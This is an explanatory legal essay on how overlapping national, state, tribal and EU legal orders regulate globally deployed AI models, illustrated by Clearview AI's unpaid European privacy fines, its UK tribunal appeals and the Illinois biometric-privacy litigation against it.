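# Overlapping Legal Orders and the Governance of Globally Deployed AI Models

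## Who can make, apply and enforce rules for a model used everywhere

A legal order is a body of rules with its own institutions for making and applying them. Tribal nations, US states, countries and the European Union are all legal orders, and more than one can govern the same person or conduct. AI models create many such overlaps because a company can train a model in one place, run it on servers in several others and offer it over the internet almost everywhere. Several governments may then regulate the same product, sometimes with different demands, and none controls all of it. Lawyers dealt with similar overlaps in shipping, tax, antitrust and the early web long before AI, and courts and regulators now apply the tools from those fields to AI companies.

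A hypothetical developer has its headquarters in California and trains its model in a data centre in Texas. It runs the model on servers in Ireland and Singapore to answer users' questions, and a subsidiary in Dublin runs its European business. Some users live in Jakarta, and others live on the reservation of a tribal nation, a Native American people that the United States recognises as having its own government and inherent sovereign powers. At least eight authorities have some power over this company, but what each can do to it varies greatly.

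### Making rules, hearing cases, compelling obedience

International lawyers divide a government's power into three parts. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the power to make rules for certain conduct or persons. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the power of a court or tribunal to hear a case against a particular party. Jurisdiction to enforce is the power to compel compliance, for example by seizing assets, blocking a service or arresting someone. The division matters because different limits apply to each power, as *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction* (Ryngaert, 2021) explains.

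Suppose Indonesia passes a law requiring every chatbot to label its answers as machine-made. The legislature prescribes the rule, and an Indonesian court adjudicates when it hears a complaint about a developer's unlabelled answers. Enforcement begins only when officials try to collect a fine or order local network operators to cut off the service, so the developer could break the law and lose the case without paying anything.

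A country needs a legal ground to make rules about a foreign company. The *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States* (1987), a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of American lawyers, lists the usual grounds. Territory covers people and things present in the country, and conduct that takes place wholly or in substantial part there. The effects ground covers conduct abroad that has, or is intended to have, a substantial effect inside the country. Nationality allows a country to regulate its own people and companies wherever they act. A narrower ground covers conduct abroad that threatens the country's security.

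| The developer's link | Who can claim power to make rules | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters in California | California, the United States | Nationality; decisions that managers take there |
| Training in Texas | Texas, the United States | Conduct and equipment on the territory |
| Servers in Ireland and Singapore | Ireland and the EU; Singapore | Equipment and computation on the territory |
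| Subsidiary in Dublin | Ireland, the EU | Nationality of the subsidiary; its presence on the territory |
| Users in Jakarta | Indonesia | Effects on people there |
| Users on a reservation | The tribal nation, the United States, often the surrounding state | Effects on people there, subject to US law on tribal powers |

These grounds come from international law. Inside the United States, the constitution and federal law divide power among the federal government, the states and tribal nations, and federal law can displace state law, a rule called preemption. The Dublin subsidiary also gives the company an establishment, meaning a stable presence in a territory, and under many European rules the place of establishment decides which national regulator takes charge.

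Some of the links in the table are weaker than others. The institute's newer summary, the *Restatement (Fourth)* of 2018, narrows the effects ground. As reproduced in H2O's *Territorial Principle*, the rule requires conduct to have a substantial effect and no longer mentions effects that were merely intended. That change might help a developer with a few dozen users in Jakarta, but not one with a million. In *Jurisdiction to Adjudicate Under Customary International Law*, Dodge, Roberts and Stephan (2018), who drafted the jurisdiction chapters, report that customary international law now requires states to have a "genuine connection" with whatever they regulate. Customary international law is the unwritten law that grows out of what states consistently do from a sense of legal obligation. Ryngaert regrets that the drafters did not define the phrase further, because some territorial links may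 be too weak to count. He asks whether a payment in dollars gives the United States a genuine connection merely because it clears through an American bank account. A question typed in Jakarta and answered by a server in Singapore raises much the same doubt about Singapore's power over the answer.

The law of jurisdiction mostly lacks a way to choose among countries that all have good grounds to regulate. The 1987 *Restatement* treated reasonableness as a binding limit, so a state with a valid ground still had to hold back where regulating would be unreasonable given other states' interests. The 2018 version keeps reasonableness only as a guide for American judges interpreting American statutes. Ryngaert dislikes this change but concedes most of the evidence for it. He could find only two decisions that supported a customary rule, one German and one American, and in a 1988 competition case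 the EU's highest court declined to weigh foreign interests at all. He would rather derive the limit from broader principles such as proportionality and non-intervention, but this is more an argument about what the law should recognise than a description of what courts do. Both Indonesia and California may therefore regulate the developer, which has no reliable way to resist Indonesia's rules by arguing that California has a greater interest in it.

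### Why rules travel further than force

The classic statement of the limit on enforcement comes from a 1927 decision of the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice. A French steamer, the *Lotus*, and a Turkish ship, the *Boz-Kourt*, had collided on the high seas, and eight Turkish sailors and passengers died. Turkey prosecuted a French officer, Lieutenant Demons, for involuntary manslaughter. France argued that Turkey had to identify a rule of international law permitting the prosecution, while Turkey argued that it could prosecute unless a rule forbade it. The court decided for Turkey.

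The judges reasoned, in the text that WorldCourts publishes, that a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless custom or a treaty allows it. Within its own territory, however, a state has wide freedom to apply its laws, and the jurisdiction of its courts, to people and acts abroad. Later practice has limited that freedom by requiring the genuine connection. According to Dodge and colleagues, the ban on enforcing abroad has not changed.

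A parliament can write a rule about conduct abroad without sending anyone across a border, and a second parliament can write its own rule about the same conduct. But seizing a server or a bank account must take place in a particular country, and that country's government decides who may do it. Ireland can act directly against the Dublin subsidiary's accounts and the Irish servers. Indonesia, where the company has only users, can order Indonesian network operators to block the service, but it needs American help to collect money in California.

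Dodge and colleagues find no rule of customary international law that limits whom a court may summon, apart from immunities such as a foreign state's immunity from being sued. French courts can hear a case because the plaintiff is French. German courts can hear one because the defendant owns property in Germany, even if the property is unrelated to the dispute. American courts can hear one because the defendant was handed the court papers while briefly visiting the United States. Other governments consider these practices excessive, but they refuse to honour the resulting judgments rather than protest that the practices are illegal.

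EU law bars member states from using these excessive grounds of jurisdiction against defendants who live in another member state, but it allows them against everyone else and does not let other members refuse to enforce the resulting judgments. Because the developer's Californian parent company is based outside the EU, a French user could in principle sue it in France on the basis of the user's own connection with France, and an Irish court would have to enforce the judgment against the parent's assets in Ireland. Ryngaert thinks customary international law may limit courts too, though the absence of protests over many decades is evidence against this view.

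### Private claims and regulators' orders

Judges handle cross-border private disputes under rules called conflict of laws or private international law. The main forum for unifying these rules is the Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH), an intergovernmental organisation with origins in 1893. Bernasconi (2020), then its Secretary General, listed four key questions in *The Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH)*. The first three are which state's authorities may decide the matter, which state's law applies to it, and how other states can recognise and enforce the decision. The fourth concerns cooperation. Some lawyers use "conflict of laws" only for choice of law, the step at which the court picks the governing law, but Droz and Dyer, also officials of the Conference, describe a broader usage that includes jurisdiction and the recognition of judgments.

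If a user in Jakarta follows the model's bad medical advice and wants compensation, an Indonesian court might hear the case because the harm happened there. It would then have to choose between Indonesian law and Californian law, which the developer's terms of service probably name. If the user wins and the developer owns nothing in Indonesia, the user must ask a Californian court to enforce the judgment, and that court will apply its own tests before it does.

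The HCCH's *Private International Law Aspects of the Digital Economy* (2026) finds that recent AI legislation, including the EU AI Act, leaves open how existing conflict-of-laws rules apply to AI disputes and how far compulsory consumer protection overrides the parties' choice of law. Contracts that software agents make with one another pose a harder problem, because the traditional tests depend on where somebody made or performed the contract. The organisation's staff proposed only to keep monitoring the subject.

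A regulator trying to collect a fine abroad is in a worse position than the injured user. English courts will not enforce "a penal, revenue or other public law of a foreign State", according to the textbook rule that the UK Supreme Court examined in *Skatteforvaltningen v Solo Capital Partners LLP (in special administration) and others* (2023). The textbook calls the principle almost universal for penal and tax laws. The rule also bars disguised attempts to enforce such laws. In a 1950 Irish case, the court rejected a claim that a liquidator brought in a company's name, because its only purpose was to pay a Scottish tax debt.

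Judges have offered two explanations for the rule. The first is that a government collecting a tax or penalty is exercising sovereign power, and doing so inside another country infringes that country's independence, even if the government goes through the local courts. The second is that the rule spares judges the embarrassment of judging a foreign government's policies. The UK Supreme Court preferred the first, and pointed out that English judges regularly criticise foreign governments, for instance in asylum cases. American courts still give some weight to the second. If the British judges are right, a court that refuses to help a foreign government collect is applying the *Lotus* limit within its own country.

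An English court may hear a claim even when the claimant is a foreign public authority. In the 2023 case, the Danish tax authority sued for about £1.44 billion that it alleged fraudsters had tricked it into paying out as tax refunds. The court let the claim proceed because Denmark was trying to recover money as any fraud victim might, not to collect unpaid tax. An Indonesian agency could likewise sue the developer in England for breach of an ordinary contract, but an attempt to enforce the agency's fine for unlabelled answers there would probably fail because the fine is a matter of public law.

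Treaties can override the rule, and many do for tax debts. The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019 does not help regulators in this way, because it covers only civil and commercial matters. Nielsen, in *The Hague 2019 Judgments Convention*, calls its scope relatively narrow even within those matters, but he thinks the narrow scope is justified if more countries join as a result.

### When two rules really collide

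Two laws on the same subject often impose cumulative duties, meaning that a company can comply with both. If Indonesia requires a label on every answer and the EU requires a label plus a written risk assessment, the developer can do so by following the stricter law. In a true conflict, obeying one law means breaking the other, as when one country orders the developer to keep its chat logs for five years and another orders it to delete them after one year.

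American judges have taken a similar approach. In *Hartford Fire Insurance Co. v. California* (1993), which Ryngaert discusses, reinsurance companies in Britain faced an American antitrust suit over conduct that British regulators already supervised. The US Supreme Court's majority saw no conflict between the two countries' laws because British law did not require anything that American law forbade. Justice Scalia objected strongly that the majority had given too little weight to Britain's interests. His objection was valid, and it also applies to AI. A government that chooses not to restrict a practice has also made a policy choice, but under the majority's test a stricter foreign rule always prevails over that choice.

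Complying with several jurisdictions' rules at once still costs money. *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026), a law student's essay on Völkerrechtsblog, compares the EU's pre-market assessments, China's content controls and South Korea's labelling rules. It argues that large companies can pay for separate compliance teams, while mid-sized ones must leave markets or run legal risks. The essay gives no figures, so the size of the burden remains unclear.

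A developer can sometimes avoid a true conflict by geoblocking, which means refusing or changing a service according to the user's apparent location. This works tolerably for rules about what a model may tell people. It works less well for rules about how a company trains the model, because the developer usually trains it once and offers the same model everywhere. A strict training rule in one large market may therefore change the product for users far outside it, an example of what scholars call regulatory spillover.

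People easily mistake a difference between laws for a true conflict, as an older internet dispute shows. In 2000 a French court ruled against Yahoo, the American web company, because people in France could reach Nazi memorabilia and Holocaust denial material through its auction sites, in breach of French law. Yahoo argued that the First Amendment, the American guarantee of free speech, protected what it transmitted from the United States. But the First Amendment allowed Yahoo to carry the material without requiring it to, so Yahoo could obey both countries' laws by removing the items. In January 2001 it announced new rules that did roughly that, while still contesting the French order in an American court.

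### Is the overlap a defect?

In *Global Legal Pluralism* (2007), Berman uses the Yahoo case to argue that legal orders will continue to overlap. Yahoo complained that France was exporting its law. Berman replies that if France could not keep the material from French users, the United States would in effect be exporting the First Amendment to everyone else. Because the transaction took place both inside and outside France, he argues, its location could not determine whose rules should govern.

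Berman's framework is legal pluralism, which refers both to the coexistence of several legal orders with authority over the same people or conduct and to the study of that coexistence. The idea developed in research on colonies, where imperial law was layered over indigenous law, and on religious communities that lived under both church and state. Berman applies it globally and rejects two common remedies for overlap.

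One remedy is to give each state sole authority over its territory and shut out foreign rules, which Berman calls sovereigntist territorialism. Its defenders say that only a territorial nation can make law with a democratic mandate. Berman answers that states choose to enter treaties, and that foreign ideas become domestic law only when domestic legislators or judges adopt them. This answer works for treaties but is weaker for a foreign regulator acting alone, whose rules nobody in California voted for or agreed to. His argument that isolation fails in practice is stronger. A company that wants customers in France will follow French orders whatever an American court declares, and the United States itself pursues foreign websites over spam, gambling and child abuse images.

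The other remedy is to harmonise the rules so that the same ones apply everywhere. Berman grants that this lowers costs and uncertainty, but objects that a universal rule is often the rule of the powerful, and that countries lose the chance to try different solutions and learn from one another. He also expects harmonisation to be slow, since states tend to write down agreements they have already reached. The history of the Hague Conference (HCCH) supports this expectation. In 1992 it began work on a single convention covering both the jurisdiction of courts and the enforcement of judgments. By the HCCH's own account, the project shrank to a 2005 convention on cases where the parties have agreed on a court, and the convention on judgments came only in 2019. In late 2025, EAPIL's *HCCH Public Consultation on Parallel Proceedings and Related Actions Draft Text* (2025) was still inviting comments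 on a draft about how to handle related cases running in several countries at once.

Berman proposes replacing both remedies with procedures that keep the overlap and make it bearable. Courts should defer to another community's rule where they can and explain themselves where they cannot, and states can agree to recognise one another's standards. He points to Germany, whose constitutional court holds that judges must take rulings of the European Court of Human Rights into account but must disregard any that contradict the German constitution. Open clashes have nevertheless been rare. Berman admits that his approach does not determine which rule should win or who decides, which is a serious gap for a developer facing a true conflict. His lead example is also weak evidence for dialogue, since Yahoo gave way while it still wanted to do business in France, and there is little sign that anyone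 was persuaded. The claim that overlap is unavoidable is much better supported than the claim that it is beneficial.

The sharpest criticism of legal pluralism is that it counts too much as law. Tamanaha (2021), in *A Reconstruction of Transnational Legal Pluralism and Law's Foundations*, objects that Berman treats nearly every social rule as law, from the rules of university tenure committees to the manners of people waiting in line. The anthropologist Sally Engle Merry had already asked in 1988 where law stops and mere social life begins. John Griffiths, the leading advocate of legal pluralism for two decades, eventually abandoned the concept and suggested "normative pluralism" instead. Tamanaha defines law by convention, as what people in a society generally recognise as law. This definition includes the legal systems of France and Massachusetts but not Harvard's internal rules. It also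 makes a developer's usage policy a private rule system rather than law, even if the policy affects what users can do more than most statutes do.

Tamanaha also doubts that practising lawyers need any of this theory. When several laws bear on a case, they use ordinary doctrines on choice of law and validity, as they have for decades. That seems right about courtrooms, but his test still has a practical consequence, because it makes law depend on recognition by the community that lives by it, not by outsiders. In 1877 a New Zealand judge declared that Maori customary law did not exist, and Maori communities went on living by it. By the same test, the tribal nation's rules in the developer's case are law whether or not the company accepts them. Whether the tribal nation can make an outside company obey them is a separate question of jurisdiction.

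### Choosing a court and choosing a location

Companies and claimants can try to influence which authority acts. In forum shopping, a party picks the court or regulator it expects to treat it best from those already open to it, without changing the underlying facts. The Jakarta user might sue in California, hoping for higher damages and for a judgment that needs no recognition abroad, since the developer's assets are there. The developer also forum shops when its terms of service send all disputes to a court it likes.

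In regulatory arbitrage, a company chooses where to locate its staff, training or legal home so that lighter rules apply. The Völkerrechtsblog essay describes a version in which firms operate from permissive countries and reach stricter markets through intermediaries. How well this works depends on the basis for each rule. Moving training runs out of Texas may free the developer from Texas's rules on training, and moving its headquarters abroad may weaken California's claim to regulate it. Neither move affects Indonesia's claim, which rests on the users in Jakarta.

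## Clearview AI and the European fines it did not pay

Clearview AI is an American company that sells police forces a search engine for faces. Data protection authorities in four EU countries have fined it roughly €100 million in total for building the search engine from their residents' photographs, and it has apparently paid nothing. The company has no office in the EU or Britain, and it had no customers there when the fines began. European regulators can therefore make rules for Clearview, but they have almost no assets to seize.

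### From a photograph to a name

*The Information Commissioner v Clearview AI Incorporated* (2025), the Upper Tribunal's decision and the main British judgment on the company, describes how the product works. Programs called scrapers visit public web pages and copy the pictures, along with the page address, the caption and, on social media, the name and description on the profile. Clearview throws away pictures without faces. For each remaining face, an algorithm computes a facial vector, a long list of numbers that is similar for similar faces. The system stores similar vectors close together to make searches faster. In October 2022 the database held more than 20 billion images and was growing by an estimated 75 million a day. The company now claims more than 60 billion, according to noyb, an Austrian privacy group.

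A police officer uploads a picture of an unknown suspect. The system computes a vector for the face, compares it with the stored vectors and returns up to 120 thumbnails in order of similarity, each with a link to the page it came from. The officer, not the system, decides whether two pictures show the same person. In the examples the British judges saw, the results revealed people's occupations, relationships and habits, and whether police had ever arrested them.

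Clearview's scrapers do not bypass passwords, but some run by its contractors ignore robots.txt, the standard file websites use to restrict crawlers.

### "Monitoring" from another continent

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers companies that handle personal data through an establishment in the EU. Article 3(2) extends it to companies without one if they (a) offer goods or services to people in the EU or (b) process data in ways "related to" monitoring behaviour that takes place in the EU. Britain kept nearly the same text when it left the Union. Clearview was not selling to Europeans, so the regulators had to rely on point (b). Jurisdiction under that point rests on a version of the effects ground in international law, since Clearview works in America but affects people in Europe.

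A face search does not obviously monitor anyone's behaviour. The First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against decisions by the UK's data protection regulator, considered the question in 2023. Four conditions had to be met, and only the last caused real difficulty: someone processed personal data, the data concerned people in the UK, the company had no establishment there, and the processing related to monitoring those people's behaviour in the UK.

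Under the tribunal's test, a description of behaviour needs a verb, so where people are, what they are doing and whom they are with all count, while a name or a hair colour does not. An officer who uses search results to work out where a suspect has been is therefore monitoring behaviour. The tribunal held that Clearview itself was not monitoring, because turning faces into numbers and sorting them reveals nothing about what anyone did. But the company collected and sorted the pictures solely so that its clients could search them, which made its processing "related to" their monitoring. The tribunal added that, on a narrower reading, any company could escape the law by outsourcing the monitoring.

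In 2025 the Upper Tribunal read the law more broadly, holding that automatically collecting, sorting and storing data can itself be monitoring if the purpose is to make later profiling possible, even if no human watches and a different organisation does the profiling. Other companies that scrape the web have reason to worry about this reading. A developer gathering text to train a language model could argue that it does not collect the text to profile anybody, but the strength of that argument would depend on what its customers do with the model.

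### Five penalties

The GDPR normally puts one national authority in charge of a company that operates across the EU, but only if the company has an establishment there. Clearview has none, so each country's authority could act separately.

| Country | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | €20 million (2022) | Unpaid, no appeal |
| Greece | €20 million (2022) | Unpaid, no appeal |
| France | €20 million (2022), plus €5.2 million (2023) for disobeying the first decision | Unpaid, no appeal |
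| Netherlands | €30.5 million (2024) | Unpaid, no appeal |
| United Kingdom | £7,552,800 (2022) | Under appeal |

The EU penalties add up to €95.7 million. The evidence that Clearview has not paid them comes from noyb, which is campaigning to have them enforced. Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* repeated the claim in October 2025, and Clearview did not immediately respond to the news agency's request for comment. A company that expects nobody to collect a fine has little reason to pay lawyers to contest it, and Clearview did not contest the EU fines.

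### The British appeal

Britain is the exception. In May 2022 the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, fined Clearview and ordered it to stop collecting UK residents' data and delete what it had. Clearview had run a trial between June 2019 and March 2020 in which a few British clients made 721 searches, but it had no British customers by the time of the fine. It appealed in June 2022, challenging the findings against it and the Commissioner's jurisdiction.

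The First-tier Tribunal dealt with jurisdiction first and gave its decision in October 2023, almost a year after the hearing. It rejected Clearview's argument about monitoring, but the company still won the case. The GDPR does not apply to activities "outside the scope of Union law", and the tribunal found that all of Clearview's clients were foreign police or security bodies and their contractors. It concluded that Clearview's own processing was therefore outside the GDPR too, although the company had built its case on jurisdiction around the territorial question.

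The Upper Tribunal overturned that decision on 6 October 2025. The lower tribunal had given a possible reason for excluding the clients' activities but none for excluding Clearview's, and the judges called its conclusion a non sequitur. In their view, the exclusion covers only matters that EU member states have kept for themselves, such as national security, so a private American company cannot rely on it merely because it works for governments.

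Clearview had also argued that judges should read the law narrowly, both out of respect for other states and because it is futile to legislate for foreigners whom nobody can reach. British courts presume that Parliament does not regulate people abroad, but the judges replied that clear words override this presumption and that Article 3(2) expressly covers companies outside the territory. A law can therefore be valid even where nobody can enforce it, which is consistent with the distinction in international law between the power to make laws and the power to enforce them.

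The ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) quotes the Commissioner, John Edwards, saying that the ruling should give people confidence that his office "can and will act on their behalf". The judgment supports the claim that the office can act, but it settled only whether he could issue the notices and gave him no new means of collecting money in New York.

In December 2025 the Upper Tribunal gave Clearview permission to appeal again, and the Court of Appeal heard the case on 19–21 October 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) sets out the three grounds of appeal, relying on the written argument of Privacy International, a charity that supports the regulator. Clearview argues that it does not monitor anyone, that its processing is not related to its clients' monitoring, and that services to foreign states fall outside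 the law in any case. According to the charity, the third ground fails automatically if the court finds that Clearview itself monitors people, because the company does not claim state immunity for its own activities.

No judgment appears to have followed by early December 2026. If the regulator wins, the case goes back to the First-tier Tribunal, which must decide whether Clearview broke the law and whether the fine was right. No court has ruled on either point in the more than four years since the fine.

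### Would deletion end the business?

Clearview argues that an order to delete data could put it out of business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). The argument has some merit. To delete British faces, the company must first find them, and most pictures carry no record of where the person lives. Cameras often store a photograph's location in the file, but social media sites usually remove it on upload. When Clearview checked 3 billion of its images in January 2022, it estimated that only 2% still had this information. Even a known location doesn't establish where someone lives, since a picture taken in London may show a tourist from Ohio. If the order required Clearview to be certain that no British faces remained, it could safely comply only by deleting nearly all its images.

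But Clearview has already done roughly the same thing for Illinois. After a settlement there in May 2022, it made photographs with an Illinois location unsearchable and stopped computing vectors from images whose metadata pointed to the state. It did the same for images on servers with Illinois internet addresses and on websites with words such as "Chicago" in their addresses. These filters miss many faces, but the company stayed in business after installing them. Nothing obvious prevents it from doing the same with British cities and addresses ending in ".uk". It also once let UK residents ask to have their pictures removed.

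Clearview's customers would probably notice little if it deleted British residents' images. The First-tier Tribunal thought foreign police were less likely to find a British resident in a search unless the crime or threat crossed borders. Whether a deletion order would be fatal to Clearview therefore depends on how precise the deletion must be. The Upper Tribunal said proportionality would be relevant when the First-tier Tribunal considers the notices themselves. Similar orders from every European country would have a larger effect, though the faces that American police most often search for would remain.

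The fines would be a greater danger to the company if anyone could collect them. *In re: Clearview AI* (Hamilton, 2026), an opinion of the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, reports that a mediator, a retired judge, attested from the company's confidential accounts that Clearview could not pay a judgment even in the tens of millions of dollars. The plaintiffs' lawyers valued the company at about $225 million in January 2024, and the EU fines amount to roughly half of that.

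### Why American courts do not collect foreign fines

Clearview is headquartered in New York and incorporated in Delaware, so a European authority trying to collect a fine would have to ask an American court to enforce it. The court would apply much the same rule that English judges apply to foreign penal and tax claims. The American version goes back to Chief Justice John Marshall, who wrote in 1825 that no country's courts execute the penal laws of another. In *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), the US Supreme Court held that whether a law is penal depends on whether it punishes a wrong against the public or compensates a private person for an injury. A GDPR fine almost certainly counts as penal, because it punishes and deters, and the money goes to the state. Most American states have also adopted a model statute on foreign money judgments that excludes fines and penalties.

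The 2019 Hague convention on judgments does not help regulators avoid this rule. A French resident who won compensation from Clearview in a French court would have a better chance of enforcing the judgment in New York than the French regulator has of collecting its fine there, because a claim for compensation is a civil matter.

The US Constitution creates a separate obstacle. In *Matusevitch v. Telnikoff* (1995), a federal court refused to enforce a British libel judgment because it conflicted with the First Amendment. Congress wrote that approach into law in the SPEECH Act of 2010, after complaints that claimants were suing American writers in London to take advantage of English libel law. Under the Act, an American court may enforce a foreign defamation judgment only if the foreign law protected speech at least as well as American law does, or if the defendant would have lost under American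 law. The Act also lets the defendant ask a court to declare the judgment unenforceable before the claimant tries to enforce it.

The SPEECH Act covers only defamation, so it does not help Clearview. The company could still argue that the First Amendment protects copying and analysing public photographs. It made that argument in Illinois, but in 2021 a state judge refused to dismiss a privacy suit on that ground. The rule against enforcing foreign penalties is therefore its more reliable defence, and it applies whether or not a face search counts as speech.

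### Suing the regulator first

Some companies have asked an American court to declare a foreign penalty unenforceable before anyone tries to collect it. Yahoo did this after a French court ordered it to act against Nazi memorabilia on its auction sites, with a penalty of 100,000 francs for each day of non-compliance. A federal court in California declared the order unenforceable in 2001, but an appeals court of eleven judges threw out that ruling in 2006 by six votes to five. Three of the six thought California had no jurisdiction over LICRA and the UEJF, the French anti-racism groups that had brought the original case. The other three thought the dispute was premature, because the groups had never tried to collect and Yahoo had already changed its rules. Yahoo ended the litigation without the declaration it wanted, although *Yahoo v LICRA* is often remembered as a victory for American free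 speech.

4chan, an American message board, faced a similar problem twenty years later. Ofcom, the British media regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act, which requires websites with British users to assess the risk of illegal content and keep children away from pornography. Ofcom decided that the Act applied to 4chan because over 7% of the site's users were British. 4chan advertised that figure to its customers and claimed more than 20 million monthly visitors. In August 2025, 4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, sued Ofcom in Washington. They argued that Ofcom's threats and fines were foreign judgments restricting speech, according to Court Watch's *4chan and Kiwi Farms sue the UK over its age verification law*.

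Ofcom kept fining 4chan while the suit was pending. *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* (Curcio, 2026) lists £20,000 in October 2025 for withholding information, daily penalties that reached £6,000, and a further £520,000 in March 2026, mostly for missing age checks.

Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the suit on 15 September 2026. American law generally makes foreign governments and their agencies immune from lawsuits, with an exception for commercial activity. He found that the exception did not apply because Ofcom had been regulating. Reason's *4chan & Kiwi Farms Can't Sue U.K. Internet Regulator in American Court* (2026) quotes his explanation that the companies had treated the courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield". He did not decide whether Ofcom had violated anyone's rights.

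The judge did indicate what would happen if Ofcom tried to collect. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026) quotes him as noting that American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the Constitution, and that they need not enforce foreign penal judgments even when the Constitution is no obstacle. Byrne, who is 4chan's own lawyer, treats these remarks as a victory. They do not bind later courts, because the judge did not need them to reach his decision, but they fit the older cases well. Byrne wrote in October that the case was over for all practical purposes.

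Ofcom's wider record supports part of his view. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) relays a report by the political site Guido Fawkes on evidence that Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, gave to a parliamentary committee that month. Companies had paid two of the eleven fines issued under the Act since March 2025. Of the sites that had not paid, four had geoblocked the UK and three were still running unchanged. Dawes accepted that if foreign courts stood in the way, Ofcom would reach a point where "we won't be able to recover that money". Geoblocking still partly serves a regulator that wants to protect British children, because it makes the site unavailable in Britain.

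Regulators cannot get the same result by blocking Clearview as by blocking 4chan. 4chan needs to reach British users, and the British authorities can seek to have it blocked. Clearview collects photographs from Europe but does not sell its service there, so blocking it in Paris would not affect a search in Texas.

Two bills before Congress, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act, would remove foreign regulators' immunity in cases like 4chan's and let Americans sue them in federal court. Either bill would let companies bring the kind of suit that Judge Contreras refused to allow. They could sue a regulator just for sending them orders, even if it never tried to collect a fine.

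### Going after the managers

European authorities cannot seize Clearview's bank accounts, but they may be able to act against its managers if they travel to Europe. When the Dutch authority announced its fine in 2024, it said it would investigate whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable. In October 2025, noyb filed a criminal complaint with Austrian prosecutors against Clearview and its managers.

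The complaint relies on Article 84 of the GDPR, which allows member states to add their own penalties, and on a section of Austria's data protection law that makes certain violations a crime. Unlike regulators, prosecutors can pursue individuals and use the EU's arrangements for cross-border criminal cases. Max Schrems, the lawyer who leads noyb, said states already run such cases over stolen bicycles. According to noyb, executives could face prison and personal liability, particularly if they travel to Europe.

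The criminal complaint is a more credible threat than another fine, though it is easy to overrate. Prosecutors must first take it up and then prove that particular people committed a crime, which is harder than showing that a company broke a rule. Extradition from the United States is unlikely, because treaties generally require the conduct to be a serious crime in both countries. Hamilton observes that the opponents of the American class settlement identified no statute that Clearview's current practices clearly violate. Clearview's managers may in practice just have to avoid Europe. That would matter little to people whose customers are mostly American police, but much more to the head of a big AI developer with offices and investors in several European capitals.

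Britain has a similar tool in the Online Safety Act. *A Byrne storm is brewing*, a note on the Act by the law firm Katten, warns that people overseas could face fines or imprisonment and risk arrest when they travel to the UK.

Authorities can also act against users on their own territory. The First-tier Tribunal noted that the Information Commissioner could proceed against a British police force that used Clearview unlawfully. That would help keep the product out of Britain, but it would not remove British faces from the database.

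### How Illinois got further

Clearview did not ignore Illinois, whose 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) regulates the collection, possession, disclosure and sale of fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the eyes, hands or face. As Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) explains, people can sue under the law. Damages are fixed at $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, plus legal fees, and a court can also order the company to stop. At the lower rate, a million residents could claim $1 billion, more than four times what Clearview was worth.

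The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued Clearview in an Illinois state court and settled in May 2022. The settlement permanently bars Clearview from giving private parties anywhere in the United States access to its database except in compliance with BIPA, the Illinois biometric privacy law. It also required an opt-out programme for Illinois residents. According to noyb, Walmart and Bank of America had used the software before Clearview withdrew from the private market. Biometric Update's *US biometric data privacy lawsuit against Clearview concludes after 5 years* describes the settlement as ending sales to private organisations altogether.

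A separate group of class actions sought money, and a judicial panel sent eleven of them to a federal court in Chicago. There the plaintiffs combined claims for everyone in the United States whose face was in the database with stronger claims for residents of Illinois, California, New York and Virginia. Negotiations first collapsed because the plaintiffs wanted a large cash payment that Clearview could not afford. In 2023 the two sides agreed on a share of the company instead. If Clearview sold itself, merged or listed on the stock market, the class would receive the value of a 23% stake, which the plaintiffs' lawyers put at $51.75 million. A court-appointed official could also sell the stake or, until the end of September 2027, demand 17% of the company's revenue since the settlement's final approval.

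Schaack (2025), in *Injury Equity*, calls this new kind of deal a "future stakes settlement" and presents it as a response by plaintiffs' lawyers to companies that cannot pay damages. She also criticises the Clearview deal for turning victims into shareholders, who gain if the company that harmed them does well. Public Citizen, a consumer group, raised a similar objection on behalf of two members of the nationwide class and appealed after the trial judge approved the settlement in March 2025.

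The Seventh Circuit cancelled the approval on 13 July 2026, so the class has received no equity. The judges objected to how the plaintiffs had divided the stake. Each Illinois resident would have received ten shares of the fund, each resident of the three other favoured states five, and everyone else one. All those who approved this division for the class belonged to a favoured group. The judges thought the ranking might well be right, since BIPA gives Illinois residents the best claims, but nobody had negotiated on behalf of the people who would receive one share. They had no objection in principle to payment in equity or to the absence of an order against Clearview's practices. They sent the case back to the trial court.

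Illinois residents may now have less bargaining power. In April 2026 the same court ruled that a 2024 amendment to BIPA, which limits each person to one recovery instead of one per scan, applies to lawsuits already pending. The fixed damages are still large enough to bankrupt Clearview, which gives both sides a reason to settle again.

Illinois got further than the European countries mainly because Clearview is an American company. The Constitution requires each state to honour the civil judgments of the others, so a private plaintiff who wins in Illinois can collect in New York. Clearview could ignore the Greek regulator, but if it ignored the lawsuit in Chicago, it risked a default judgment and the seizure of its assets. BIPA also lets the people affected sue for themselves, whether or not a public authority has the budget or the will to act, and most courts treat their damages as compensation.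 France could copy the private claims and the fixed damages, but French plaintiffs would still need an American court to enforce their judgments.

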